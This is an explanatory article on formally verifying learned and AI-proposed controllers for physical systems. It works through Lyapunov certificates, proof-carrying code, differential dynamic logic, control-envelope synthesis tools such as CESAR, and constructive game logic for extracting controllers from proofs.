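# Verifying learned controllers for safety-critical physical systems without relying on how they were trained

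## The control loop, the property to be proved and what has to be trusted

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Examples include autopilots and the programs that set the flow of an infusion pump or fire a spacecraft's thrusters as it docks. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote controllers as short formulas and worked out on paper what those formulas would do. Engineers now also train controllers, usually as neural networks, or ask a language model to propose one. The results can perform very well, but nobody can tell from reading several thousand trained weights what the machine will do in a state it has never been in.

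Formal verification of learned controllers is the attempt to prove that a machine under such a controller stays out of danger, with a proof that a separate program can check. It draws on control theory, where such proofs go back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892, and on the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. The hope is that an engineer or an aviation authority could accept a controller because its proof has been checked, without relying on any assumptions about the training run or the AI system that produced the controller. Current practice falls short of this. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop with thirty participants, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call the assurance of such systems unresolved. Their reasons include physical surroundings that are hard to model and components that are black boxes.

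### The loop

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with future commands, determines how it will behave. These are position and velocity for a cart on a rail, and two positions and two velocities for a spacecraft approaching a docking port in two dimensions. An action is a command to the motors, valves or thrusters. A digital controller measures the state, computes an action, holds that action for a fixed time called the sampling period, and then measures again. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each one's output is the other's input. A learned policy is a controller produced by training.

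Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a loop, from state z to the next state z⁺, as

z⁺ = z + (F(z) + B·u(z) + ε)·δ

F is the plant's own motion, u(z) is the network's output, the matrix B maps each command to the coordinates it affects, and δ is the sampling period. The term ε is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, which may take any value in a stated set. Each state therefore has a set of possible successors, and a proof has to cover all of them.

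A cart on a rail makes a small enough example to do everything by hand. Let x be its position in metres, v its velocity and u the acceleration that the motor supplies, with a sampling period of half a second and no disturbance:

x⁺ = x + v/2
v⁺ = v + u/2

The controller is u = −x − 3v/2. It pulls the cart towards x = 0 and brakes it in proportion to its speed. The two coefficients could have come from a textbook, a training run or a language model.

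A proof about the controller alone may be useful, but it does not show that the whole system is safe. For example, a network proved never to command more than 1 m/s² of acceleration could still push the cart steadily off the end of its rail. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system with a neural controller, also says that tools that verify a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop remains safe over time. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)), a network N inside conventional software S inside a physical world W. The safety property must be proved for W(S(N)), even if part of the proof concerns N alone.

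### What there is to prove

Most of the field deals with three kinds of property. Safety means that the loop never enters a set of bad states. Stability means that it settles at a chosen state and, if it starts close by, stays close by. A reach-avoid property requires the loop to reach a goal set without entering a bad state on the way. Abate (2025) notes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that this combines a safety property with a requirement that something good eventually happens. None of these properties can replace another. For example, a cart with locked wheels is safe but never reaches a goal, and a stable cart may hit a wall before it settles.

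Akinwande and colleagues make reach-avoid exact for a run of T steps. For every starting state there must be some step, no later than T, at which every state the loop could be in, whatever the disturbances have been, lies in the goal set. And at each step from 0 to T, no state that the loop could be in may lie in the set that is unsafe at that step. (They call a system "safe" when both conditions hold. Here the word covers only the second.)

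With half-second steps and T = 50, that definition covers only the first twenty-five seconds and places no limit on what the machine does afterwards. This can be enough for a docking manoeuvre with a definite end, but not for an infusion pump that runs for days. Raising T helps less than one might expect. At each step, the usual tools compute an outer estimate of the reachable set, meaning all the states the loop can have entered. Each estimate is a little too large, and the next one starts from it. According to *Vancomycert*, these errors compound until guarantees without a time limit are out of reach.

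Guarantees for all time come from a different argument. The proof uses a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and shows that one step from any state in the set ends in the set. By induction, the loop never leaves it. Such a set is called an invariant, and proving it requires reasoning about only one step, however long the machine runs. The hard part is finding the set. Daggitt and colleagues use the classic example of a car steering along a straight road in a crosswind. If the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road. This guarantee has no time limit T, but it depends on the conditions about the wind and the sensor, which somebody has to justify separately.

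### Why testing cannot settle rare failures

One reason to seek a proof is that showing a very low failure rate by running the machine takes a very long time. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). If the true rate were p or worse, a clean run of T hours would have a probability of at most e^(−pT), which drops to 5% when pT reaches ln 20, just under 3. It therefore takes about 3/p failure-free hours to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, and about 4.6/p hours for 99% confidence. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates both figures.

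Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give as the most frequently quoted requirement for airliners fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Showing that by test takes three billion clean hours. One aircraft would need some 340,000 years, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340. Nor is the requirement extravagant. By Littlewood and Strigini's reckoning, a fleet of a thousand aircraft that just meets it still has about one chance in ten of such a failure over thirty years, and that is from one critical system among many. (The requirement formally excluded software faults. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software where everything else carries a number.)

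Other calculations lead to the same conclusion. In a 1993 NASA study, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli take a somewhat stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with ten thousand. Littlewood and Strigini also try a Bayesian calculation that starts from ignorance. After a billion hours without failure, the odds are even that the next failure will occur within another billion.

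These figures are also optimistic, because the formula holds only under conditions that Ladkin lists: the inputs in service must follow the same distribution as the inputs on test, the chance of failure must not depend on the system's history, and the testers must notice every failure. In one assessment he recounts, a developer assured the assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS in any way. They switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Learned policies add another difficulty, because each round of retraining produces a new program. Littlewood and Strigini make a corresponding point about repairs to ordinary software. A bad fix can make things worse by an unbounded amount, and testing can give confidence that it hasn't only if the repaired program runs for a long time.

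Simulation is a partial solution. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, can simulate three billion hours in about four months. But the results depend on the simulator's equations and on the distribution of scenarios its builders chose. A proof about the same equations depends on them just as heavily, but it establishes more because it needs no distribution and covers every state in the region, including those that a sampler would visit once in ten billion hours.

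### Three senses of "independent of training"

A proof that holds only if the training went well would lose most of this benefit. But "independent of training" can mean several things, and a method may be independent in one sense but not in others.

In one sense, verification is independent of training when the checker takes nothing from the training process except the deployed controller, meaning the formula or weights that will run on the machine. It does not use loss curves or a record of good behaviour in a simulator. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help design spacecraft controllers. In its docking problem, the deployed controller is a table of eight gains, and the check needs those gains, the certificate and the equations of motion. A method loses this kind of independence when it verifies a full-precision network but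 the vehicle runs a compressed copy.

Another meaning of not relying on training is that the theorem should hold whatever the data, the reward or the algorithm were. Abate describes a recent method that, instead of checking a certificate exhaustively, derives a statistical guarantee from the samples used to train it. This method scales better and does not need a full model of the plant, but the guarantee depends on how the samples were collected, so the theorem's assumptions again include the data.

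In the most demanding sense, the user does not have to trust the supplier either. A network verifier is a tool that proves or refutes a statement about a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. It may print "verified" after analysing only the weights, without using training data or assuming anything about it, but the user still has only that verdict to go on. To remove this dependence, the tool has to output a certificate, which is a mathematical object, such as a function or a written-out proof, that a second, simpler program can use to confirm the result. It then makes no difference whether the proposer, meaning whatever produced the controller or the certificate, was careful, careless or dishonest.

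### Untrusted search, trusted checking

This division of labour between a proposer and a checker comes from operating systems. Application programs run faster inside the kernel, the core of the system, but a faulty one can crash the whole system. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and accept any program that comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) presented the general method and the theorems behind it.

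The consumer, the party that will run the code, sets a policy covering which operations a program may perform, under what conditions, and what must hold when the program starts and when it returns. The producer compiles the program, and both sides separately compute a logical formula, called the verification condition, from the machine code. The formula is constructed so that if it can be proved, the program obeys the policy. The producer finds a proof and attaches it to the code. The consumer then checks that the attachment is a valid proof of its own formula. Because the consumer computed that formula from the code it received, a valid proof about some other program will not match. Once the check has passed, the code can run any number of times with no further tests.

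For each loop, the producer must also supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every iteration. In Necula's worked example, a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up a list, the invariant gives the types of the values in two registers. The consumer does not have to trust the invariant, because if it is wrong, the formula that contains it has no proof. Checking an invariant is mechanical, although finding a good one can take ingenuity.

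Under Necula's scheme, the consumer trusts a short validation program and the soundness of the policy. Tampering with the code or the proof in transit usually makes validation fail, and if validation still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. Necula thought a cryptographic signature from a reputable author was a weak alternative, because trusted people also make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

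Jain and colleagues apply the scheme to control and name their method after it. Their proposer is an evolutionary search, with or without a language model. The policy becomes a property such as keeping to a speed limit on the way to the docking port, and a function of the state replaces the loop invariant.

### A certificate checked by hand

For stability that function is a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the state where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Energy in a system with friction is the usual picture: if it keeps draining away, the motion has to die out. For the cart, suppose an unknown party hands over the controller u = −x − 3v/2 together with

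V = 2x² + (3/2)xv + 2v²

and claims that V is such a function. The claim takes a few lines to check. To see that V is positive, rewrite it as (5/4)(x² + v²) + (3/4)(x + v)². Both terms are squares with positive coefficients, and they vanish together only at x = v = 0.

Next, put the controller into the plant. The velocity equation becomes v⁺ = v + (−x − 3v/2)/2 = −x/2 + v/4, and the position equation is still x⁺ = x + v/2. Now compute the three terms of V at the new state:

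2(x⁺)² = 2x² + 2xv + v²/2
(3/2)x⁺v⁺ = −3x²/4 + 3v²/16
2(v⁺)² = x²/2 − xv/2 + v²/8

They add up to V⁺ = 7x²/4 + (3/2)xv + 13v²/16. Subtracting this from V removes the mixed term and leaves

V − V⁺ = x²/4 + 19v²/16

which is positive unless the cart is already at rest at the origin. V therefore falls at every step from every other state.

The same algebra gives the rate at which V falls. Since xv is at most (x² + v²)/2, V is at most (11/4)(x² + v²), while each step lowers it by at least (1/4)(x² + v²). V therefore loses at least an eleventh of its value per step, and after n steps it is at most (10/11)ⁿ times its starting value, so the cart converges to the origin from any starting state.

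There is a safety guarantee in it as well. Because V never rises, the set of states with V ≤ 2 is an invariant. A cart released at rest from x = 1 has V = 2, so it starts on the edge of that set and cannot leave. Completing the square the other way shows that V is at least 55x²/32, so inside the set |x| is at most √(64/55), or about 1.08. A buffer 1.1 metres from the origin is out of reach at every sampling instant, for ever. The first few steps from that start are:

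| Step | x (m) | v (m/s) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.500 | 1.750 |
| 2 | 0.750 | −0.625 | 1.203 |
| 3 | 0.438 | −0.531 | 0.599 |
| 4 | 0.172 | −0.352 | 0.216 |
| 5 | −0.004 | −0.174 | 0.061 |

Suppose someone changes the braking coefficient in transit, so that the controller arrives as u = −x − v with the same V attached. The drop in V over one step is now x²/4 + xv/8 + 5v²/8, which is again positive away from the origin, so the check passes. The altered controller is in fact stable, as Necula's remark about tampering suggests. If the change instead removes the braking term, leaving u = −x, the check fails, because V rises from 2 to 3.25 in one step from x = 0 and v = 1.

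A good controller can fail the check, because rejection means only that the proposed certificate does not prove the claim. For example, suppose the original controller is paired with the simpler candidate x² + v² and the system starts at x = 1, v = 0. The next state is x = 1, v = −1/2, so the candidate rises from 1 to 1.25. The checker must reject the pair even though the loop is stable. A useful proposer therefore has to find controllers that both work and can be certified.

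For their docking problem, Jain and colleagues use a certificate of the same form, a quadratic function, but with four state variables instead of two. A computer checks it within milliseconds using exact fractions. If a neural network replaces the linear formula, the drop in the certificate's value is no longer a simple sum of squares, so the checker has to bound it over a whole region of states.

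### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. In the cart example, it consists of the property, the plant model, the checker and the implementation. It does not include how the two coefficients and V were obtained.

The proved property may be the wrong one. In the table, the cart is four millimetres past the origin at the fifth step and still moving at 0.17 m/s. This does not matter if x = 0 is a parking mark, but if it is the face of a wall, the cart has hit it, even though the stability proof still holds. Jain and colleagues use a proof program to check the theorems for their best designs, and they warn that it "cannot check intent". A person has to read the theorem and decide whether it is what the mission needs.

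The plant model may be inaccurate. The cart's equations treat its velocity as constant during each half second, although the motor is changing it. With constant acceleration, a real cart would move a further u/8 metres in that time. The same V happens to pass when that term is included, but showing this requires a new calculation. The equations also put no limit on the motor's force and describe the cart only at the sampling instants.

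The checker must also be trusted. A reader can check the cart example by hand, but anything larger needs software, which can have faults of its own. The case for a separate checker depends on its being much smaller and simpler than the search whose results it checks.

The implementation on the vehicle consists of the compiled code, the processor's rounded arithmetic, the sensor that measures x and v, and the clock that is supposed to tick every half second. The docking theorems are about exact real numbers. Jain and colleagues later extended them to noisy measurements and rounding, but they assume the bound on the rounding error.

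Littlewood and Strigini identified two weaknesses of proof in 1993. The first is that a proof can contain an error, though they expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem. The second, which they considered more fundamental, is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. They thought formal methods would not solve this. They added that even if one could assign a probability to the proof being wrong, this would not give a failure rate to compare with a target of one failure in a billion hours, because a system with a faulty proof might fail constantly or almost never.

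## Proving which control actions are safe

The cart's certificate covers a single controller. After retraining the policy, engineers have to check the certificate again, and it may no longer hold. They can instead leave the policy out of the theorem and prove a rule, called a control envelope, that specifies which actions are safe in each state. Any controller that follows the rule is then safe, whether it is a textbook formula or a neural network. For a car approaching an obstacle, the envelope specifies when the car may still accelerate, and the policy determines whether it does.

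### Programs that contain differential equations

A car under digital control changes in two ways. Its computer makes decisions at separate moments, and between them position and speed vary continuously. Differential dynamic logic (dL) describes such hybrid systems with hybrid programs, which resemble ordinary programs but can contain differential equations. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, build them from these parts:

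| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | lets x follow the equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α∗ | repeats α any number of times, including none |

Several of these deliberately leave a choice open. For example, a := ∗ followed by the test ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A) stands for any acceleration within the car's limits, so it can represent a policy we know nothing about.

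The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of the program α. A safety claim usually has the form ψ → [α]φ, meaning that if ψ holds at the start, φ holds after every run of α. Loops may stop after any number of rounds, and differential equations may stop at any moment, so if φ holds after every run, it holds at every moment of the drive.

Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, B the braking deceleration, A the greatest acceleration and T the longest time between two decisions. The controller and the motion are then

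control: (?safe; a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (a := −B)

motion: t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}

The controller may choose any acceleration if the condition "safe" holds, may stay put if the car is at rest, and may always brake fully. The car then moves for at most T seconds. The constraint v ≥ 0 is there because brakes bring a car to rest and do not drive it backwards. The claim to prove is

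v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2B) → [(control; motion)∗] d ≥ 0

and the task is to find a condition "safe" that makes it true.

### One cycle in place of all time

The loop can repeat any number of times, so the proof again relies on an invariant. In dL, this is a formula J that holds at the start, implies the safety property, and stays true through one round of control and motion. Only the last condition involves motion, and it concerns a single cycle of at most T seconds.

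For the car, J should describe the states from which the car can still stop. Full braking from speed v takes v/B seconds and covers v²/(2B) metres, so a candidate for J is d ≥ v²/(2B) and v ≥ 0. This J holds at the start by assumption, and it implies d ≥ 0 because v²/(2B) is never negative. We still have to show that one cycle preserves J.

### The braking car

Let m = d − v²/(2B), the distance the car would have to spare if it braked now. J then amounts to m ≥ 0. While the car moves, d falls at rate v and v changes at rate a, so

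m′ = −v − va/B = −(1 + a/B)v

Under full braking (a = −B), m′ is zero because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. Braking therefore preserves J for as long as it lasts. Staying at rest also preserves J, since neither distance changes.

For any other permitted acceleration, 1 + a/B lies between 0 and 1 + A/B, and the speed s seconds into the cycle is at most v + As. Adding up the losses over a cycle of at most T seconds shows that m falls by no more than (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv). J therefore survives the cycle if m was at least that large when the cycle began, which means

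d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

This is the missing condition "safe", and it completes the proof. The threshold is exact for a car that accelerates at A for the whole cycle. (To keep the car from even touching the obstacle, replace ≥ with > in the conditions on d.)

With v = 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the stopping distance is 40 m and the extra term is 1.4 × 2.01, about 2.8 m. The car may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 m away. If it accelerates at 42.9 m, it reaches the next decision at 20.2 m/s with 40.89 m left and needs 40.80 m to stop. If it accelerates at 42.5 m, it has 40.49 m left and will hit the obstacle even under full braking. The extra term grows with speed, reaching 5.6 m at 40 m/s, and Quesel and colleagues warn that no constant safety margin is large enough for every speed.

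The proof holds however the controller chooses its actions, as long as those actions stay within the envelope. To apply it to a learned policy, engineers must either verify beforehand that the network follows the rule or enforce the rule while the car is driving.

### What the prover does

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, carries out such proofs by applying axioms that break a program into smaller parts. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements* (Platzer, 2024) demonstrates this with a proof about a car. A choice α ∪ β is safe exactly when α and β are both safe, so the prover splits the claim in two. If a differential equation has a simple solution, the prover replaces the equation with that solution at every time t ≥ 0. This leaves a statement about real numbers, which a procedure called quantifier elimination can decide.

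Many differential equations have no usable solution. For these, the prover works with rates of change, as in the calculation with m′. According to Platzer, dL can prove every true invariant of a polynomial differential equation, and disprove every false one, if the invariant can be expressed in real arithmetic. This result covers only the continuous motion, and no algorithm can decide safety for every hybrid system. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) reduces the claim that a controller can keep a system inside a set to an inequality on a derivative, but an implementation in KeYmaera X is still to come.

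A failed proof can also help reveal a missing condition. Quesel and colleagues gave KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, a model of the car with no condition on acceleration. The proof attempt stopped at an unproved formula that, when rearranged, was almost exactly the stopping-distance condition.

A safety proof can succeed only because the model is wrong. In another of their examples, a cruise control must not exceed a set speed. The model lets the car move only while its speed is at or below that limit. This makes speeding impossible whatever the controller does, so the proof succeeds even for a controller that always accelerates. If the model also lets the car move above the limit, the proof for this faulty controller fails. A test that can never pass has a similar effect. A program containing ?(a² < 0) has no runs beyond that point, so every safety property holds of it. The car's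 unconditional braking branch protects against this mistake.

Work of this kind extends beyond toy cars to aircraft and driving software. Platzer describes an analysis of ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's next-generation collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A single page of dL was enough to cover half a trillion cases, and the analysis turned up counterexamples in 15 billion of them. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies dL and KeYmaera X to part of Autoware, an open-source driving system.

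### CESAR: finding the envelope by playing a game

Finding J and the condition on acceleration took some insight. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates that step. An engineer supplies the possible actions, the equations of motion, the safety property and the cycle time, and leaves blanks for the invariant and for a guard on each action. CESAR fills the blanks so that the dL safety formula is valid and every state in the invariant has at least one permitted action. The second requirement rules out an envelope that forbids every action, which would otherwise pass.

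The method treats control as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment decides how long the action lasts, up to T, and whether the game continues. The controller wins if the system is safe whenever the game stops. The states from which it can always win form the largest possible invariant, and an action is permissible when one cycle of it is guaranteed to end in that set. This test is exact but impractical, because the controller would have to solve a game of unlimited length at every decision.

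CESAR therefore restricts the controller's strategies. Any state from which the handicapped controller still wins is certainly safe, so the error is always on the cautious side. The search has three steps:

1. Require the controller to choose one action and keep it for ever. For a train with the car's equations, "brake for ever" yields d > v²/(2B).
2. Work out, for each action, from which states one cycle of it ends inside that set. For acceleration this yields d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B), which is the car's threshold before simplification.
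3. Allow the controller one change of action before it settles, then two, and so on up to a limit. Stop early if a further change adds no new states.

One benchmark shows why it matters to allow changes of action. A robot moves at constant speed V, either left or down, through an L-shaped corridor of width 2R. In the vertical arm it can go down forever, so the first step classifies that arm as safe. In the horizontal arm it has to go left and then turn down, and the turn may come up to T seconds late. By allowing one change of action, CESAR adds the horizontal arm, except for a dead end, if VT < 2R, which ensures that the robot cannot pass the opening between two decisions. Allowing a second change adds no more safe states.

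On eight benchmarks, CESAR took between 14 and 49 seconds on a laptop. KeYmaera X then proved all eight envelopes in 8 to 44 seconds each. Because of this check, a mistake in CESAR's search can at worst produce an envelope that the prover rejects. For six of the eight, Kabra and colleagues also showed that no more permissive envelope exists. They did this by hand, computing the states from which the environment can force an accident and finding that these and the invariant together cover every state.

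CESAR handles only problems of a fixed form, with a finite list of actions and a controller that runs at least every T seconds. It also misses strategies that must keep switching actions forever, such as those for a car circling a track at constant speed. The main computational limit is quantifier elimination, whose worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially. On one benchmark, simplifying formulas at intermediate stages cut the time from over twenty minutes to 26 seconds.

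### Subvalue maps: envelopes for larger games

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, do not require a fixed form. Their games can nest loops and choices freely, the environment can act against the controller (such as a car ahead braking suddenly), and the goal can be to reach a place as well as to avoid one.

A subvalue map labels every part of the program with a formula describing states from which the controller can win the rest of the game. The resulting envelope allows the controller to take a branch only if the label at its start is true. In the paper's running example, the controller must keep x > 0. In each round, it can either add a to the velocity v any number of times, or subtract 1 from v and choose a new a. The environment then chooses how long x changes at rate v. The adding branch is safe when x > 0 and either v ≥ 0 or a > 0, because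 adding a positive a enough times makes v non-negative. The subtracting branch is safe when x > 0 and v ≥ 1.

Even with correct labels, the controller could reach a state where a winning move exists but the map forbids it. An inductive subvalue map prevents this by meeting a condition on each part of the program. Where the controller chooses between branches, the label before the choice must imply the label of at least one branch, and where the environment chooses, it must imply the labels of both. If the environment controls a loop, the loop's label must imply the goal and remain true after every round. If the controller controls the loop, the map must also permit a way out, or the controller could repeat the loop forever without finishing.

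The algorithm works backwards from the goal, computing each label from the one after it. At a loop, it guesses an invariant, usually by solving a simpler version of the game, then labels the loop body and checks whether the guess fits. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries another, so a bad guess takes extra time but cannot make the result unsound.

The tool solved five new problems in 21 to 233 seconds, and neither CESAR nor NYCS, an earlier tool for games with concrete numbers, could solve any of them. One required infinitely many changes of direction. Another, based on a surgical robot, allowed any non-negative damping factor, so the set of actions was infinite. On CESAR's own benchmarks the new tool took 12 to 311 seconds, almost the same as CESAR in the authors' rerun. (The rerun took up to 312 seconds on problems for which the CESAR paper had reported at most 49, on the same model of laptop,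 so the timings are only a rough guide.)

The method did worse on 25 randomly generated quadcopter problems, in which the aircraft had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. It solved 17 and timed out after twenty minutes on each of the other eight, while NYCS solved all 25. The symbolic method has the advantage that it can leave A, B and T without numerical values, so one envelope covers every train or car with those equations.

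### Zonotopes: numerical search with a proof afterwards

Symbolic methods slow down sharply as variables are added. Numerical tools can handle more variables, but they use rounded arithmetic and large amounts of optimised code. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a numerical tool to propose an envelope and dL to check it.

The tool represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all points c + Gλ, where c is its centre, the columns of the matrix G are directions called generators, and each entry of λ lies between −1 and 1. In the plane this is a polygon symmetric about its centre. The pipeline runs as follows:

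1. An optimiser searches for a large zonotope of state-action pairs that can serve as the envelope. If the current pair is in it, the state must remain safe throughout the sampling period, and at the end some new action must again give a pair in the zonotope.
2. The pipeline converts the rounded numbers in the result to exact fractions.
3. KeYmaera X constructs a Taylor model of the motion over one period: a polynomial approximation and an interval that provably bounds its error.
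4. The pipeline encloses the Taylor model in zonotopes, one for the end of the period and one for the whole of it, and shows that they lie inside the required sets.

Hellwig and colleagues prove in dL, by the same induction as for the car, that one period of this kind implies safety for all time. The state may leave the invariant set between samples as long as it stays safe and returns in time, which allows a larger envelope.

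Containment is the expensive part, since realistic envelopes have ten to twenty generators and quantifier elimination cannot cope with the resulting formulas. A witness avoids it. To show that the zonotope with centre c and generators G lies inside the one with centre b and generators H, it is enough to find a matrix Γ and a vector β with

HΓ = G, Hβ = b − c

such that the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together sum to at most 1. In one dimension, take the interval from −0.4 to 0.6 inside the interval from −1 to 1. Here c = 0.1, G = 0.5, b = 0 and H = 1, so Γ = 0.5 and β = −0.1, and the absolute values sum to 0.6. A linear program finds the witness quickly in rounded arithmetic. The theorem tolerates a small error in HΓ = G if the row sums leave enough slack, so the prover needs only to check some matrix arithmetic.

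The evaluation did not include a complete proof. It covered two systems, each with two state variables: a point mass pushed by a bounded force, and a jet-engine model with a cubic term. For both, the authors checked containment by looking at plots rather than using their theorem to prove it formally, and they reported no running times. The error bound given for the point mass is also too small to include the disturbance. It allows the position to drift from the polynomial by about a millionth of a metre per second, but the stated disturbance can reach a tenth of a metre per second. The general theorems do not depend on these examples, but the examples do not yet show how well the pipeline scales.

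### More freedom or an easier proof

An envelope that permits only full braking is easy to prove safe but useless for driving. CESAR therefore ranks an envelope higher if it has a larger invariant or, when the invariants are equal, if its guards permit more. But permissive envelopes tend to be harder to prove safe and harder to evaluate on the machine. The most permissive subvalue map always exists, but its labels can contain whole games, and no algorithm can evaluate them in general. Kabra and colleagues instead use labels made of polynomial inequalities, which a computer can evaluate quickly but which may exclude some safe actions.

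In the braking-car example, the single threshold permits only full braking below 42.8 m when the car is travelling at 20 m/s. A separate threshold for each acceleration would permit coasting down to 42 m and half-strength braking down to about 41 m. The proof would then have to include the chosen acceleration as another variable and cover the case in which gentle braking stops the car partway through a cycle.

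Simplifying the physics also makes the guard require a longer distance. A realistic braking model with friction and air drag adds five variables. Quesel and colleagues suggest replacing it with a range of possible braking strengths and using the guaranteed minimum in the guard. If the brakes usually deliver 5 m/s² but are guaranteed to deliver only 4 m/s², the guard's distance threshold rises from 42.8 m to 53.0 m.

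An engineer can sometimes prove that a simple model is safe and then build a different controller. A controller that reacts at the exact moment braking becomes necessary is simple to verify because it never has to look a cycle ahead, but it needs continuous sensing. A controller that runs every T seconds is easier to build but harder to verify. Platzer connects the two with differential refinement logic, an extension of dL that can express the claim that every run of one program is also a run of another. Once the engineer proves that every run of the periodic controller is also a run of the continuous one, the safety proof for the continuous controller also covers the periodic controller used in the car.

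## Extracting a control strategy from a proof

A control envelope rules out unsafe actions, but the system still needs a way to choose among the safe ones, which a proof can also provide. The argument for the braking car, for example, includes the rule that the car should accelerate only above the threshold and otherwise brake. If an engineer writes the argument in a suitable logic, a program can turn it into a controller.

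### Control as a game

*Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) treats control as a game between two players, Angel and Demon. Angel makes the controller's choices, and Demon makes all the others, such as how long the car moves before the next decision or what another vehicle does. Differential game logic (dGL) adds one operator to the hybrid programs of dL, written αᵈ, which swaps the players' roles inside α. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel has a winning strategy, a way of making her choices so that φ holds at the end of α whatever Demon does.

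In Platzer's example, two robots, WALL·E and EVE, move along a line. They start at most one unit apart with equal velocities. In each round, WALL·E accelerates at 1 or −1, then EVE does the same, and WALL·E chooses how long they move, up to one time unit. EVE's goal is to stay within one unit of WALL·E. She wins by copying his acceleration in every round, which keeps their velocities equal and the gap constant.

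Platzer proves that if Demon's goal is the opposite of Angel's, exactly one of them has a winning strategy from each state. His proof rules are also relatively complete, meaning they can prove every true formula about such games, given the truths of a sufficiently expressive underlying logic. Computing the winning states is much harder. The usual method starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds states from which one more round leads into the set. For some hybrid games, this process is still unfinished after infinitely many steps and has to continue into the transfinite.

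The braking car becomes a game with these rules:

1. The environment picks any number p, which stands for the proposal of an untrusted policy.
2. The controller picks an acceleration a between −B and A.
3. The environment lets the car move for any time up to T, as long as v ≥ 0.
4. The environment stops the game or starts another round.

The controller wins if d ≥ 0 whenever the game stops. The theorem to prove is that the controller has a winning strategy whenever v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B) at the start. The condition for accelerating safely is in the proof rather than the rules, so readers don't need to read it to know what was proved.

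### Winning strategies that no program can follow

A proof in dGL establishes that a winning strategy exists, but may not provide a way to compute one. For example, suppose Angel sees a real number x and must answer 0 if x ≤ 0 and 1 if x > 0. In classical logic, she has a winning strategy because every real number falls into one of the two cases. But suppose a program receives x as an endless stream of digits beginning 0.0000. If it answers 0 after reading some number of zeros, the next digit might be a 1, which would make the answer wrong, and if it keeps reading, it may never answer.

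Bohrer and Platzer (2020) point out in *Constructive Game Logic* that a proof using the law of excluded middle, which says that either P or not-P holds for any statement P, may give a strategy that branches on a condition no program can decide. Their logic drops the law and allows a proof to branch only on decidable conditions. This first version of the logic has no differential equations, and its variables are rational numbers, which a program can compare exactly. In one example, one player cuts a cake and the other picks a piece. The second player can always get at least half by comparing the two pieces.

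*Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) extends the logic to real numbers and differential equations. In the resulting constructive differential game logic (CdGL), every proof that a player can win contains a computable winning strategy. Only the controller has to play computably; because the environment includes things like wind and traffic, which are not computer programs, it may choose any real number, including an uncomputable one.

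### What the steps of a proof become

The idea that proofs are programs is known as the Curry–Howard correspondence. In CdGL, three kinds of proof step matter most for control:

- **A case split becomes a branch.** A constructive proof of "P or Q" must provide a way to tell, in each state, which of the two it establishes. For example, "x < 1 or x > 0" is true of every x, although neither half is. The proof therefore has to examine x, and the program does the same.
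- **A witness becomes a computed action.** To prove that a suitable acceleration exists, the proof must give a formula for one. The controller evaluates that formula.
- **An induction becomes a loop.** If the environment decides when to stop, the proof needs an invariant, and the loop runs for as long as the environment likes. If the controller decides, the proof must also show that some quantity, such as the distance to the goal, falls by at least a fixed amount in each round. The loop then has to end.

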